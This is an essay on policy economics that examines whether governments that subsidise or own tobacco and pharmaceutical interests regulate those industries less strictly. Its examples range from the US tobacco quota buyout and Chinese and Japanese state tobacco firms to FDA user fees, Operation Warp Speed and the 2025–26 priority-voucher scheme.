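Congress created the US tobacco programme in the 1930s to rescue farmers from low prices. The Supreme Court struck down the first version in 1936, and a 1938 law set up the system that lasted until 2004. *Tobacco Price Support* (Womach, 2005) describes how it worked. Growers voted every three years on whether to keep it. When they voted to keep it, the Department of Agriculture set a national quota, the amount of leaf it expected buyers to take at a price above a guaranteed minimum, and divided it among farms. The quota belonged to the land, so a newcomer had to buy or rent land that had one.

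When no buyer at auction bid more than the minimum, a growers' cooperative paid the farmer that price with money borrowed from the government. The cooperative stored the leaf and sold it later to repay the loan. The government absorbed any loss until 1982, when Congress, facing calls to abolish the programme, made growers cover losses with a fee on each pound. Buyers later paid part of the fee.

Meanwhile, other officials were trying to reduce smoking. The Surgeon General, the government's chief public health spokesman, reported in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer. Congress required warnings on cigarette packs from 1966 and banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from 1971. Critics complained that one department was supporting tobacco while another told people to quit.

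It would be easy to conclude that the support encouraged smoking. In fact it slightly discouraged it, because the quotas limited supply and made leaf more expensive. Zhang, Husten and Giovino (2000), in *Effect of the tobacco price support program on cigarette consumption*, estimated that the programme added 36 cents to the price of a pound of leaf, or about 21 percent. A pack contains so little tobacco that this raised its price by only about one cent, or 0.52 percent. Their result implies that smokers buy about 0.4 percent fewer cigarettes for each 1 percent rise in price:

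0.52% × 0.4 ≈ 0.21%

The U.S. tobacco programme reduced smoking by roughly a billion cigarettes a year, compared with the total of about 485 billion that Americans smoked in 1993. Some health groups defended the programme for this reason, according to IATP's *The U.S. Tobacco Program*.

### Quota owners and the buyout

The programme also gave many people an asset that lost value when Americans smoked less. Mathis and Snell write in *Tobacco in Transition* that quota owners outnumbered growers four to one, since many had stopped farming and rented out their quotas. Grise's *Tobacco* reports that the typical rent in North Carolina in 1993 was around 35 cents a pound, on leaf that sold for $1.68. *Economic Approaches*, a chapter of a 2000 report by the U.S. Surgeon General, includes one estimate that doubling the federal cigarette tax in 1983 would have cost quota owners 13 percent of their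 rental income.

In *Impact of the Tobacco Price Support Program on tobacco control*, Zhang and Husten (1998) reviewed the research and concluded that the owners' opposition to smoking controls probably did more harm than the higher leaf price did good. This is plausible, but they could calculate only the effect of the price. The effect of the opposition is a judgement, and cigarette companies would have fought the same controls with their own money.

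The US Congress treated tobacco leniently. In the 1970s, it left cigarettes out of the main laws on dangerous consumer products and toxic substances. Separate departments already handled tobacco promotion and health policy, but Congress controlled both, and the tobacco-growing states had influence there.

The end of the US tobacco quota programme is a rough test of whether quota owners had held back regulation. By 2002, competition from foreign tobacco and falling cigarette sales had cut quotas to less than half their 1998 level, and owners wanted compensation while they still had quotas to give up. In October 2004, Congress abolished the quotas and the guaranteed price. Quota owners received $7 a pound and active growers $3 a pound, in instalments over ten years.

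Cigarette manufacturers and importers paid about $10.1 billion for the buyout, including losses on stored leaf. Spread over ten years and about 20 billion packs a year, that is roughly five cents a pack, or five times what the price support had added. The companies recovered some of this because the buyout ended payments they had promised to growers, and they also gained from cheaper leaf.

In 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power to regulate tobacco. The timing suggests that quota owners had been an obstacle, but other things had changed too. Philip Morris, the largest cigarette company, had lobbied for FDA regulation since 2002. Competitors who feared that regulation would protect Philip Morris's market share had helped defeat it. The 2008 election then gave Democrats the presidency and larger majorities in Congress.

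### Europe paid growers directly

In the early 2000s the European Union paid tobacco growers about €1 billion a year in subsidies, most of it in Greece, Italy and Spain. The Mail & Guardian's *EU to stop subsidising tobacco crops* (2004) called tobacco Europe's most subsidised crop, at £5,250 a hectare. The blog Viragem Research (2008), citing the European Commission, put subsidies at 98 percent of tobacco farms' revenue in the three largest producing countries in 2000. It also compared €337 million in tobacco subsidies with a €16 million fund for warning Europeans about smoking. The EU financed that fund with a small share of the subsidies.

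Yet the EU tightened its smoking rules throughout this period. It banned tobacco advertising on television in 1989, required larger warnings and lowered the limit on tar in 2001, and banned most cross-border advertising in 2003. Europe's top court struck down an earlier advertising ban in 2000, but the government that sued was Germany, which grew little tobacco.

The way the EU paid growers may explain why the subsidies did so little damage to the rules. An American quota owner lost income whenever people smoked less. European growers earned almost nothing from selling their leaf, so warning labels barely affected them, and they had far more reason to lobby for the subsidy than against the labels. Much of the tobacco that Europeans smoked also came from elsewhere, as the British minister Lord Whitty told the House of Lords (Hansard, 2004).

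In April 2004, EU agriculture ministers agreed to break the link between the tobacco subsidy and the amount of tobacco a farmer grew. Member states could phase in the change from 2006 to 2009, and according to the European Commission, the EU has paid no specific subsidy for raw tobacco since January 1, 2010. Half of the old money went into general farm payments, according to an Irish minister's answer to parliament (Oireachtas, 2015), and the rest was for rural development.

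Some support continued in other forms. Agence Europe's *Aid for tobacco producers decoupled* (2010) reported that four countries planned special aid for the sector in 2010. S&P Global estimates that tobacco farmers still receive around €100 million a year through payments based on land area. These payments don't reward farmers for growing more tobacco, but they help tobacco farms stay in business. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Cigarette factories suck in €1.5m of EU funding* (2010) found that EU regional funds had helped equip cigarette factories and train their workers.

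### Governments that make cigarettes

A government that owns a cigarette company profits from each extra pack sold, as any other owner does. At least 18 governments own part of one, according to *When governments own tobacco companies, who watches out for your health?* (2025), an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom The Examination. Together these companies make more than half the world's cigarettes.

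China has the largest state tobacco company and the closest ties between company and regulator. The State Tobacco Monopoly Administration regulates the industry, and the China National Tobacco Corporation makes nearly all of the country's cigarettes, but in practice they are one organisation with two names. In 2023 the industry produced about 1.5 trillion yuan in taxes and profits, equal to roughly 7 percent of government revenue. Until 2018 the ministry that supervised the monopoly also led China's work on the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty.

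The monopoly can decide whether a tax reduces smoking. When the government raised the cigarette tax in 2009, the monopoly absorbed the cost and kept shop prices the same, so smokers had no new reason to cut down. The state collected more tax but less profit from its own company. After another increase in 2015, the monopoly raised prices, and sales fell that year and the next. The law looked similar both times, but the results differed because the state gave its company different instructions.

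In 2018 China separated the two roles at the level of ministries by giving its health commission responsibility for the treaty. Little seems to have changed. The Examination reports that China Tobacco has a seat on the committee that sets smoking policy, that the government has often sent three or more of the company's employees to treaty meetings, and that cigarette sales rose between 2018 and 2023. In 2025 the country still had no national ban on indoor smoking and no picture warnings on packs. This fits the idea that separating the roles does little when the same leaders still rely on tobacco revenue, though the separation was incomplete because China Tobacco has a seat on the committee.

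Japan turned its tobacco monopoly into a company, Japan Tobacco, in 1985. By law, the finance ministry must keep at least a third of the shares. It also collects the tobacco tax and oversees the warnings on packs, under a 1984 law that aims for the "sound development" of the industry and stable revenue. Murphy and Crossley (2019), in *Smoking cessation*, calculated that the state's shares would yield about 100 billion yen in dividends in 2018. Japan Tobacco's tobacco taxes for the latest financial year came to over 864 billion yen, more than eight times as much. Most of the government's financial interest would therefore remain if the ministry sold its shares.

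Japan's written rules are fairly weak. Its health ministry proposed a ban on smoking in nearly all restaurants and bars, but lawmakers in the governing party blocked it in 2017. In 2018 parliament passed a weaker law that exempted small existing restaurants and bars, which made up more than half of the total. Restaurant owners and the tobacco industry both opposed the ban, so the government's shares in Japan Tobacco were at most one cause of the weaker law.

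Thailand is the best counterexample. The finance ministry runs the state cigarette company, but a committee led by the health ministry sets tobacco control policy, and the law keeps agencies with a conflict of interest off that committee. Thailand has raised tobacco taxes and required graphic warnings, and in 2019 it became the first Asian country to require plain packs. The state company's sales fell by half between 2013 and 2022, probably in part because it lost customers to Philip Morris, which cut prices after the tax system changed in 2017.

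Thailand's committee did not control everything, and the cabinet repeatedly postponed a higher tax on cheap cigarettes, partly to protect growers and the state company. Strong controls may have suited the state company at first. In 1990 an international trade panel ruled that Thailand could not ban imported cigarettes but could apply health rules to all brands equally. Two years later Thailand banned advertising, which hurt foreign newcomers more than the state company, whose brands were already well known.

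A state's stake in a tobacco company can bind later governments, as in Laos. In 2001 Laos formed a joint venture with the British company now called Imperial Brands, on terms that capped cigarette taxes for 25 years. Tirole saw this danger in long-term commitments, which can protect a government's friends after it has left office. The Examination found that the deal also secretly sent millions of dollars to a relative of one of the country's leaders.

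Countries without state cigarette companies vary just as much. Britain and Australia have high taxes, plain packs and indoor smoking bans. American packs in 2025 still carried text warnings that Congress had written in 1984, and the United States has never ratified the WHO treaty. Indonesia, where private companies dominate and men smoke at one of the highest rates in the world, hasn't ratified it either.

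### Article 5.3 of the tobacco treaty

Nearly all the governments that own tobacco companies have joined the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which took effect in 2005. Article 5.3 requires members to protect their health policies from "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". In most countries this mainly means limiting lobbyists' influence, but in China and Japan, where the state has a stake in the industry, it means protecting health policy from another part of the government.

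In 2008, the members of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control adopted the *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*, which are based on the principle that the conflict between the tobacco industry and public health is "fundamental and irreconcilable". Under the guidelines, governments should treat a state-owned tobacco company like any other, keep the people who set smoking policy separate from those who manage the company, and leave its representatives out of their delegations to treaty meetings.

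The guidelines, which are not binding, allow countries with a state tobacco company to keep investing in tobacco as long as this doesn't prevent them from carrying out the treaty. They advise countries without one not to invest. They also recommend that government bodies have no financial interest in tobacco unless their job is to manage the state's shares. In effect, members with state companies chose to keep their stakes and separate ownership from regulation.

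Most members have done little. *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making* (Fooks, Smith and colleagues, 2017) compared documents from 155 countries with 24 of the recommendations and found that countries had carried out 16 percent of them on average, or about four each. The figure may be too low, because the study relied heavily on countries' own reports and only 15 of the 104 governments emailed replied. The study left out the recommendations on state companies, so it gives no direct evidence on whether governments that own tobacco companies separate the two roles. New measures usually covered only the health ministry, which is not enough in a country where the finance or industry ministry owns the company.

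Vietnam's tobacco industry is largely state-owned. Higashi, Khuong and colleagues (2011), in *The development of Tobacco Harm Prevention Law in Vietnam*, interviewed and surveyed the people involved in drafting the country's tobacco law. They found that the health, finance and industry ministries all had a major say and wanted different things. Parliament nevertheless passed the law in 2012.

### What dependence on revenue does

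Every government that taxes cigarettes has some financial interest in smoking. The effect on policy depends on the type of rule.

Suppose a government collects a $1 tax on each of 100 million packs that sell for $6. Raising the tax by 50 cents increases the price by about 8 percent. If smokers respond as they did in the estimate for American leaf, sales fall by about 3 percent, to 97 million packs, and revenue rises from $100 million to about $145 million. An indoor smoking ban that cut sales by the same amount would reduce revenue to about $97 million. A government that wants revenue therefore has reason to prefer cigarette taxes to other controls, although the loss from an indoor ban is small. China in 2009 was an exception, since the monopoly did not pass the tax on to smokers.

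American states gained another financial interest in cigarette sales in 1998, when 46 of them settled lawsuits over the cost of treating sick smokers. The cigarette companies agreed to pay them more than $200 billion over 25 years. The payments rise by at least 3 percent a year for inflation, but they also fall roughly in line with the number of cigarettes the companies ship. With the minimum 3 percent increase, a state due $100 million a year would continue to receive about that much if shipments fell by 3 percent a year. If shipments fell by 6 percent a year, it would receive about $72 million a year after ten years.

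Many states and counties sold bonds to be repaid from future settlement payments, and spent the cash on roads, budget deficits and other needs. In most of these deals, investors bear the loss if the payments fall short, so a state that sold its payments this way had less to lose from a fall in smoking than one that kept them. It still had something to lose, because it would get the payments back once it had repaid the bonds. Commentators often say that these governments needed people to keep smoking, but this applies to some bonds in New York and California, where the state promised to help if the payments fell short.

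The clearest sign that the settlement affected enforcement came in 2003. An Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes, and required a $12 billion bond before the company could appeal. Philip Morris warned that it might go bankrupt and miss its next payment to the states. The attorneys general of more than thirty states, whose offices had helped win the settlement, asked the court to lower the bond, and the judge did. The Illinois Supreme Court later threw out the verdict.

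States adopted stricter rules even though they depended on the settlement payments. Twenty-one states raised cigarette taxes in 2002 alone, and many banned smoking in restaurants and bars during the following decade. But states spend less than 3 percent of their tobacco income on helping smokers quit or persuading others not to start. Kentucky spent half of its settlement money on helping tobacco farmers switch to other crops.

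### Rules, enforcement and smoking rates

Studies that compare many countries have found no clear link between state ownership of tobacco companies and weaker written rules. *Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures* compared a 2019 index of tobacco industry interference in policy with WHO's 2021 scores for tobacco controls in 30 countries. Countries with more interference tended to have weaker controls, and a link that strong would appear by chance in fewer than 4 percent of samples. But the index was not significantly higher in countries with state tobacco companies. The researchers suggest that a monopoly has less reason to advertise or to court new smokers, but they also warn that their sample included few countries with state companies. The study could easily have missed a real difference.

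According to The News International's *50% of global combustible cigarette market controlled by governments*, a 2020 report likewise found no clear difference in health policy or disease between countries with and without large state stakes in tobacco. The report deserves less weight because its press release promoted the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which Philip Morris International financed.

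There is much less evidence about enforcement. The 30-country study found some sign that advertising bans were less effective where the industry interfered more, but it doesn't single out state companies. In China, the monopoly weakened the effect of the 2009 tax, yet Shanghai, home to one of the country's most profitable state cigarette makers, banned smoking in indoor public places in 2017 and fines businesses that allow it. City officials can enforce such a ban without closing a factory. In Lebanon, The Examination reports that lobbying by the state monopoly stalled advertising limits and picture warnings before they could be enforced.

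Smoking rates differ widely among countries where the state has a stake in the tobacco industry. In China, about 28 percent of adults smoked in 2010 and 27 percent in 2018. In Japan, the share fell from about 23 percent in 2009 to 17 percent in 2019, despite the weak rules. Many Japanese smokers switched to heated tobacco, but national surveys count that as smoking too. In Thailand, the share fell from about 32 percent in 1991 to 17 percent in 2021. Smoking can also decline while a government supports tobacco growers. In the United States, consumption per adult was 42 percent below its 1963 peak by 1993, when the quota programme was still running.

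Selling the state tobacco company can increase smoking. The Examination cites research by the US National Cancer Institute showing that cigarette consumption rose sharply in several former Soviet countries after governments sold their monopolies without first passing effective controls. Foreign competition had a similar effect in Japan. The American government pressed Japan to open its market in the 1980s, and the American share of cigarettes sold rose from 16 percent in 1986 to 32 percent in 1987. *Framing international trade and chronic disease* describes research finding that adult smoking stopped falling for a time and more teenage girls smoked. Private companies advertised more aggressively and competed on price, which the monopolies had not done.

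Some public health researchers want governments to use their ownership of tobacco companies to reduce sales. Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden do this with alcohol, through state shops that limit opening hours and offer no discounts, and their people drink less than the European average. A government could order its cigarette company to sell fewer cigarettes, but it would have to give up the income. None of the state tobacco companies that The Examination investigated has such a mandate.

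## Does supporting the drug industry make medicine regulators less strict?

Good regulation of medicines may increase drug companies' sales, whereas a good smoking rule reduces cigarette companies' sales. Patients and doctors can't test a drug themselves, so they may buy more of what a trusted regulator approves. The United States spends heavily on its drug industry, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs companies may sell. Since 1992, drug companies have also paid a large part of the FDA's costs.

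### Public money for drug makers

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had a budget of more than $45 billion in 2023, spends most of its money on grants to universities and other research centres. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, universities and small companies can patent what they invent with federal money and license the patents to drug makers. The government may license one of these patents to someone else if the owner fails to make the invention available, but no agency had done so by the end of 2024.

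Since 2004 the government has also promised to buy medicines against threats such as anthrax before companies finish developing them. It limits liability too. Since 1986, people who believe a childhood vaccine harmed them have had to seek compensation from a special fund before suing the manufacturer.

The NIH, the FDA and Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, all belong to the Department of Health and Human Services, so one secretary is responsible for both supporting the drug industry and regulating it. But this support gives the government less reason to be lenient than a loan to a power station would. Research grants rarely give it a financial stake in one product, and as an insurer it loses money when the FDA approves an expensive drug that doesn't work.

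In 2021, for example, the FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, although none of the eleven outside advisers who voted on the main evidence thought it showed that the drug worked. Biogen, the manufacturer, priced it at $56,000 a year. Medicare, which is run by the same department that oversees the FDA, then refused to pay for Aduhelm outside clinical trials, which limited the effect of the FDA's leniency.

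### What companies pay the regulator

User fees go from companies to the regulator, the opposite direction from government support. A regulator that depends on fees may worry about its own budget, while a government that funds companies may worry about its investment. Evidence that fees weaken reviews would therefore not show that research grants or vaccine contracts weaken them too.

Congress created the fees in the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 after years of complaints that the FDA was too slow, some of the strongest from AIDS activists. In *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, Grabowski and Wang describe a bias towards caution at the FDA, where officials suffer more for approving a dangerous drug than for delaying a good one. Some supporters of nuclear power see the same bias in the NRC.

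Under the Act, companies pay a fee when they apply to sell a new drug, and the FDA promises to finish 90 percent of its reviews on time. The limit is six months for "priority" drugs, which may be a large advance on existing treatments. For other drugs, it was twelve months at first and later ten. The FDA can meet a deadline by either approving or rejecting a drug.

Congress sets a formula for the total fees that the FDA collects each year, and each company pays a share, so approving one more drug does not increase the agency's income. The FDA is still under pressure because the fee law expires every five years, and an agency that kept missing its deadlines could lose the money that pays many of its reviewers. By 2008, fees covered about half of the $680 million that the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs.

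Reviews became much faster. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) reports an average review time of more than 29 months in 1992, compared with a median of 12 months for standard drugs and 8 for priority drugs today. The Chamber, a business lobby, credits the fee law for the whole change. Ernst Berndt and colleagues, whose estimate Grabowski and Wang cite, attributed about two-thirds of the drop in review times between 1992 and 2002 to the law, since reviews were already getting shorter.

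The fees could also have drawn attention away from safety, because for the first ten years the FDA could spend them only on reviewing new drugs and so had no extra money to monitor drugs already on sale. This is the problem of competing tasks that Holmstrom and Milgrom described, in which a task that is easy to measure, here meeting deadlines, draws effort away from tasks that are harder to measure.

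### Are drugs approved near a deadline less safe?

The best-known evidence comes from a 2008 study by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn. They compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They reported that 14 percent of the near-deadline drugs later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3 percent of the others. A severe problem meant a withdrawal or a new "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest.

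FDA officials found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted missing four or five black box warnings but said the FDA's own records had missed many too. He released the raw data with a 151-page memo. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15 percent of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5 percent of 226 others. These percentages represent about 13 drugs and 11 drugs, so a few more mistakes could change the result a good deal.

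In a larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) first checked whether deadlines affected when the FDA approved drugs. For each month of a review, they estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug it had not yet approved. Under the fee law, this chance was about eight times as high for priority drugs in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth. It then dropped about twelvefold by the eighth month. There was no such peak before the law.

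Approvals of standard drugs peaked in the twelfth month until the deadline moved to ten months in 1997, and then peaked in the tenth. It is hard to see what besides the deadline could have moved the peak.

The researchers then followed 337 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2007, accounting for the disease, the novelty of the drug and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black box warning. If 4 percent of other drugs received one, about 12 percent of near-deadline drugs would. The odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high, though withdrawals are so rare that this figure is much less certain. The researchers suspect that reviewers short of time cut back on the last stage, when they settle the warnings and plan how to tell doctors about the risks.

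In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed the data, correcting what they described as clear errors and adding other possible causes of safety problems. The link was no longer robust or statistically significant. Nardinelli worked for the FDA and had criticised the 2008 study, so he had a reason to defend the agency. Still, a link that disappears after changes like these is a weak basis for policy.

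Reviewers may also take longer over drugs that worry them, and those drugs would be more likely to reach the deadline and to have safety problems later, even if nobody rushed. A December 2025 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, summarised by AJMC, fits this explanation. Drugs whose reviews lasted more than 400 days took about a sixth as long as other drugs to need their first safety action. But Carpenter and colleagues partly answer this concern, because their comparison group included drugs that missed the deadline, which should have been among the most worrying. They also got similar results when they compared near-deadline drugs with drugs approved after a similar time before the fee law.

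Mary Olson compared fast and slow reviews of 310 drugs approved from 1990 to 2001, using reports of serious reactions that doctors and patients send to the FDA. According to AHRQ's *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a review 10 months shorter was associated with 12 percent more serious reactions in the first two years and 11 percent more deaths. Once Olson accounted for speed, the fees had little connection with reactions. This is evidence that any harm came from faster reviews rather than from the fees.

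Grabowski and Wang used the same kind of reports for 293 drugs and found no reliable link between review time and serious reactions. But they found that a drug already on sale abroad for a year caused about 20 fewer serious reactions annually in the United States than one launched there first. Faster reviews could therefore have made drugs riskier by ending the period in which Americans learned from patients in other countries. Olson measured drug use through household medical surveys, while Grabowski and Wang used sales, and it isn't obvious which is better.

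### What patients gain from speed

Getting drugs earlier also helps people, so a loss of safety would not prove that the deadlines were a mistake. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that faster access under the fee law saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that the loss from reduced safety was no more than about 56,000. Philipson and Sun estimated a gain of $18 billion to $31 billion against a safety cost of at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion.

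The 56,000 figure is not a firm upper limit, because it counts harm only from drugs that companies submitted under the fee law and later withdrew for safety reasons. It leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale with stronger warnings. Even so, the unmeasured harm would have to be more than twice as large as the measured harm to cancel the lowest estimate of the gain.

Regulators also rush approvals without a fee law. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators in several countries approve more drugs before holidays and at the ends of months and years, and that these drugs cause more hospital stays and deaths than other drugs. About 20 percent of each year's approvals come in December. The same researchers, writing for the Cato Institute, estimated that rushed approvals cause 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year. They suggested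 spreading approvals more evenly or checking some of the drugs again before final approval. A legislature could do either without changing who pays the regulator.

### Judging vaccines the government had already bought

Operation Warp Speed was a stronger test of state support. President Trump announced it in May 2020 as a programme of the health and defence departments to have a COVID-19 vaccine ready by January 2021. The government paid companies to make doses while they were still testing the vaccines, so that doses would be available sooner if the tests went well.

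The government risked different amounts of money on each vaccine. Moderna received about $2.5 billion to develop its vaccine and supply 100 million doses, and AstraZeneca could receive up to $1.2 billion. Pfizer took no money for development. It signed a $1.95 billion contract for 100 million doses, which the government would pay for only if the FDA authorised or approved the vaccine. This was a simple form of conditional support. The government had an additional stake in Moderna's vaccine because it used a technique that NIH scientists had helped to invent, and Moderna later agreed to pay $400 million for a licence.

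The political stake was probably larger than the financial one. Trump repeatedly suggested that a vaccine might be ready before the presidential election on November 3.

The government tried to separate supporting vaccines from regulating them. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine centre, helped design Warp Speed but left it in May 2020 and returned to regulation. The FDA said its reviewers had no part in the programme's investment decisions. But the health secretary oversaw both the programme and the FDA, and the president could dismiss the FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn.

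### The dispute over emergency authorisation

In an emergency, the FDA can allow a product on less evidence than it normally requires. Full approval requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works, but for emergency use officials need only reasonably believe that it may work and that its likely benefits outweigh its risks.

The FDA had used this power badly earlier in the year. In March 2020 it authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Trump had promoted, and in June it withdrew the authorisation because the drug was unlikely to help. In August, a day after Trump accused officials of delaying treatments until after the election, the FDA authorised blood plasma from recovered patients. Hahn greatly overstated the benefit when announcing this and later apologised. The government had no large investment in hydroxychloroquine at the time, so political pressure alone may explain these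 decisions.

The FDA was stricter with vaccines. In June it said it expected a vaccine to prevent at least 50 percent of cases. In the autumn it decided to ask for at least two months of safety data after the second dose for half of the people in a trial, which made an authorisation before the election almost impossible. The White House held up the guidance for about two weeks, but the FDA published the standard in papers for its advisory committee. The White House then gave way, though Trump called the rules a "political hit job".

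The results justified the wait. Pfizer's trial had more than 43,000 participants, of whom 8 vaccinated people and 162 people who had received a placebo caught COVID-19. The two groups were about the same size, so the vaccine prevented roughly 95 percent of cases:

1 − 8/162 ≈ 0.95

The FDA authorised the vaccine on December 11, the day after its advisers voted for it by 17 to 4. Newspapers reported that the White House chief of staff had told Hahn to authorise it that day or resign, which Hahn disputed. By then the evidence was so strong that the pressure probably changed the date by a day at most.

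The FDA also acted against vaccines that the government had paid for. It stopped AstraZeneca's American trial for more than six weeks after a British volunteer fell ill, although the British trial resumed within days. The FDA never authorised the vaccine. In April 2021, under President Biden, federal health officials paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six cases of a rare blood clot among the nearly seven million people who had received it. The government's financial stake did not decide these cases, perhaps partly because it had bought vaccines from several companies, so losing one would do far less harm than losing its only vaccine.

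### The companies' pledge and public trust

On September 8, 2020, the heads of nine companies, including Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, promised to seek authorisation only after large trials had shown that their vaccines were safe and effective. Companies usually ask regulators to require less, but these feared that people would refuse a vaccine they thought politicians had rushed. They gave up little by making the pledge, since the FDA already required large trials and nobody could penalise a company for breaking its promise. The pledge mainly made it harder for the White House to find a company willing to apply early.

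Surveys suggest the fear was reasonable. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who would probably or definitely get vaccinated fell from 72 percent in May 2020 to 51 percent in September. That month, 77 percent thought it likely that the government would approve a vaccine before anyone fully understood its safety and effectiveness. In a survey by KFF, a health research organisation, 62 percent worried that the Trump administration would pressure the FDA to rush.

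Willingness to get vaccinated rose to 60 percent in Pew's November survey and to 69 percent the following February, when the figure included people who had already had a dose. The FDA's firmness may have helped, but so might the trial results, the change of president and seeing other people get vaccinated. The survey questions were about political pressure, not the contracts, so the results don't show that public funding reduced trust.

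### Why drug makers might want a strict regulator

The pledge fits a more general argument that drug makers gain from a regulator that doesn't give in to their pressure. Suppose half of all new drugs are worth $1,000 to a patient, and the other half do $1,000 of harm. If nobody can tell them apart, the average drug is worth nothing and patients should refuse them all. If a reliable regulator blocks the harmful half, companies can sell the rest for up to $1,000 each, and that revenue may pay for a lot of testing.

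Lawsuits offer some evidence of this. In *Administrative Law as a Choice of Business Strategy*, the law professor Parrillo counted how often American industries sued their health and safety regulators, mainly from 2013 to 2021. Coal mines and power companies sued routinely, while drug makers, airlines and meat processors rarely did. Parrillo argues that an industry seldom sues when each company expects to deal with the regulator for many years and the rule protects the industry's own customers. Companies in that position value the regulator's guarantee and don't want customers to see them fighting it.

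The argument is much weaker when the people at risk are workers or neighbours, as in coal mining, because they don't choose whether to buy the product. Nuclear operators fit this pattern less well. Parrillo finds that they rarely sue either, even though many of the people a reactor endangers are not its customers.

It also weakens when customers can't connect the harm to the product. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. A trial reported in 2000 found more heart attacks among people taking Vioxx than among those taking an older painkiller, but the drug's label did not include information about the risk until April 2002. The manufacturer, Merck, withdrew Vioxx in 2004. Heart attacks are so common that individual doctors had little chance of noticing the extra ones, so Merck could keep selling the drug while it disputed what the trial meant.

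Even when strict regulation benefits the industry as a whole, each company would do best if the regulator were strict with its competitors and lenient with the company itself. A company with a guaranteed government order also has less need to reassure buyers. The vaccine makers had such orders, but people still had to agree to be vaccinated.

Parrillo's third reason for the lack of lawsuits is that these industries prefer quieter ways to influence the regulator. Few industries have a better opportunity for this than drug makers, who negotiate the terms of the fee law with the FDA every five years.

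### Renewing the fee law

The current fee law expires in September 2027, and FDA's *PDUFA VIII* notes that the agency will need new legislation to keep collecting fees. Orelli (2026) reported in *BIO 2026* that industry and the FDA held 127 negotiating sessions before agreeing on a draft. The FDA published minutes of the talks, and in one meeting it accepted a wording change that the industry proposed.

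The industry won at least one important change. BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) reported that the FDA had wanted a $10 million penalty for companies that run a drug's first human trial overseas. The draft instead halves the application fee for companies that run an early trial in the United States, saving them about $2 million. The fee law began as a way to pay for reviews, and this change would also use it to promote American research.

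Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026) summarises the rest of the draft, which covers 2028 to 2032. The draft would cut the programme's base revenue by about $48 million and pay outside experts to study the FDA's first reviews of applications. The experts would also recommend ways to reduce "complete responses", the letters in which the FDA declines to approve a drug as submitted. The Chamber of Commerce argues that the FDA sends too many of these letters over problems, often in factories, that it could have raised earlier. Fixing a factory problem sooner would avoid a rejection without lowering any standard. But reviewers might also become more reluctant to reject applications if they know that experts are counting their rejections.

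The draft must reach Congress by January 15, 2027. RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup* reported in November 2026 that a senior official did not expect the election results to prevent reauthorization.

### Vouchers for drugs in the national interest

In June 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, started a scheme that gives the regulator a job promoting industry. Under the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher programme, the FDA reviews selected drugs in one to two months instead of the usual six to ten. The FDA said companies receiving vouchers had agreed to goals such as making drugs more affordable or moving production to the United States. After two rounds of awards, it had chosen 15 drugs.

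These conditions concern price and location, not safety. BioCentury's *Makary's priority pathway charts new territory, linking regulatory decisions to national security* reported that the criteria did not directly concern benefit to patients, and that using a political appointee to help choose the drugs broke with precedent. A faster review can be worth a great deal to a company, so officials can now offer one in exchange for policies the president wants.

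Accounts conflict on who makes the decisions. According to FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, the usual review teams reach their own recommendations and discuss them with a special council, but the centre responsible for the product decides. Democratic Representative Jake Auchincloss wrote that the approvals were made "almost wholly" by political leaders, according to BioSpace's *FDA's Commissioner's Priority Voucher Program 'Shrouded in Secrecy,' Democratic Rep Says*. An Associated Press report published by PBS found officials unsure who had the legal authority to sign the approvals. Seven current or recent staff members described anxiety and confusion.

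Experienced regulators doubt that a month or two is enough to review a drug. Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, saw some merit in the programme but called its timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers" (Eglovitch, 2026, in *DIA*). Janet Woodcock, a former senior official, said the vouchers probably penalise every other application because staff must drop other work to hurry the chosen drugs (reported by Bloomberg Law). Signatories of a comment published by CSPI (2026), a consumer group, called the short reviews dangerous for patients. The companies are uneasy too, and their trade groups have asked the FDA to explain how it plans to run the scheme in future (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Industry groups press FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program*).

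A voucher does not guarantee approval. In February 2026 the FDA rejected bitopertin, a drug for a rare blood disorder, months after its maker had won a voucher. In May Sanofi asked to take its diabetes drug Tzield out of the programme. BioSpace described both cases and noted that Vinay Prasad, then a senior FDA official, had reportedly been sceptical of bitopertin. The rejection shows that officials can still refuse a favoured drug, but it does not show that they left the judgement to the reviewers.

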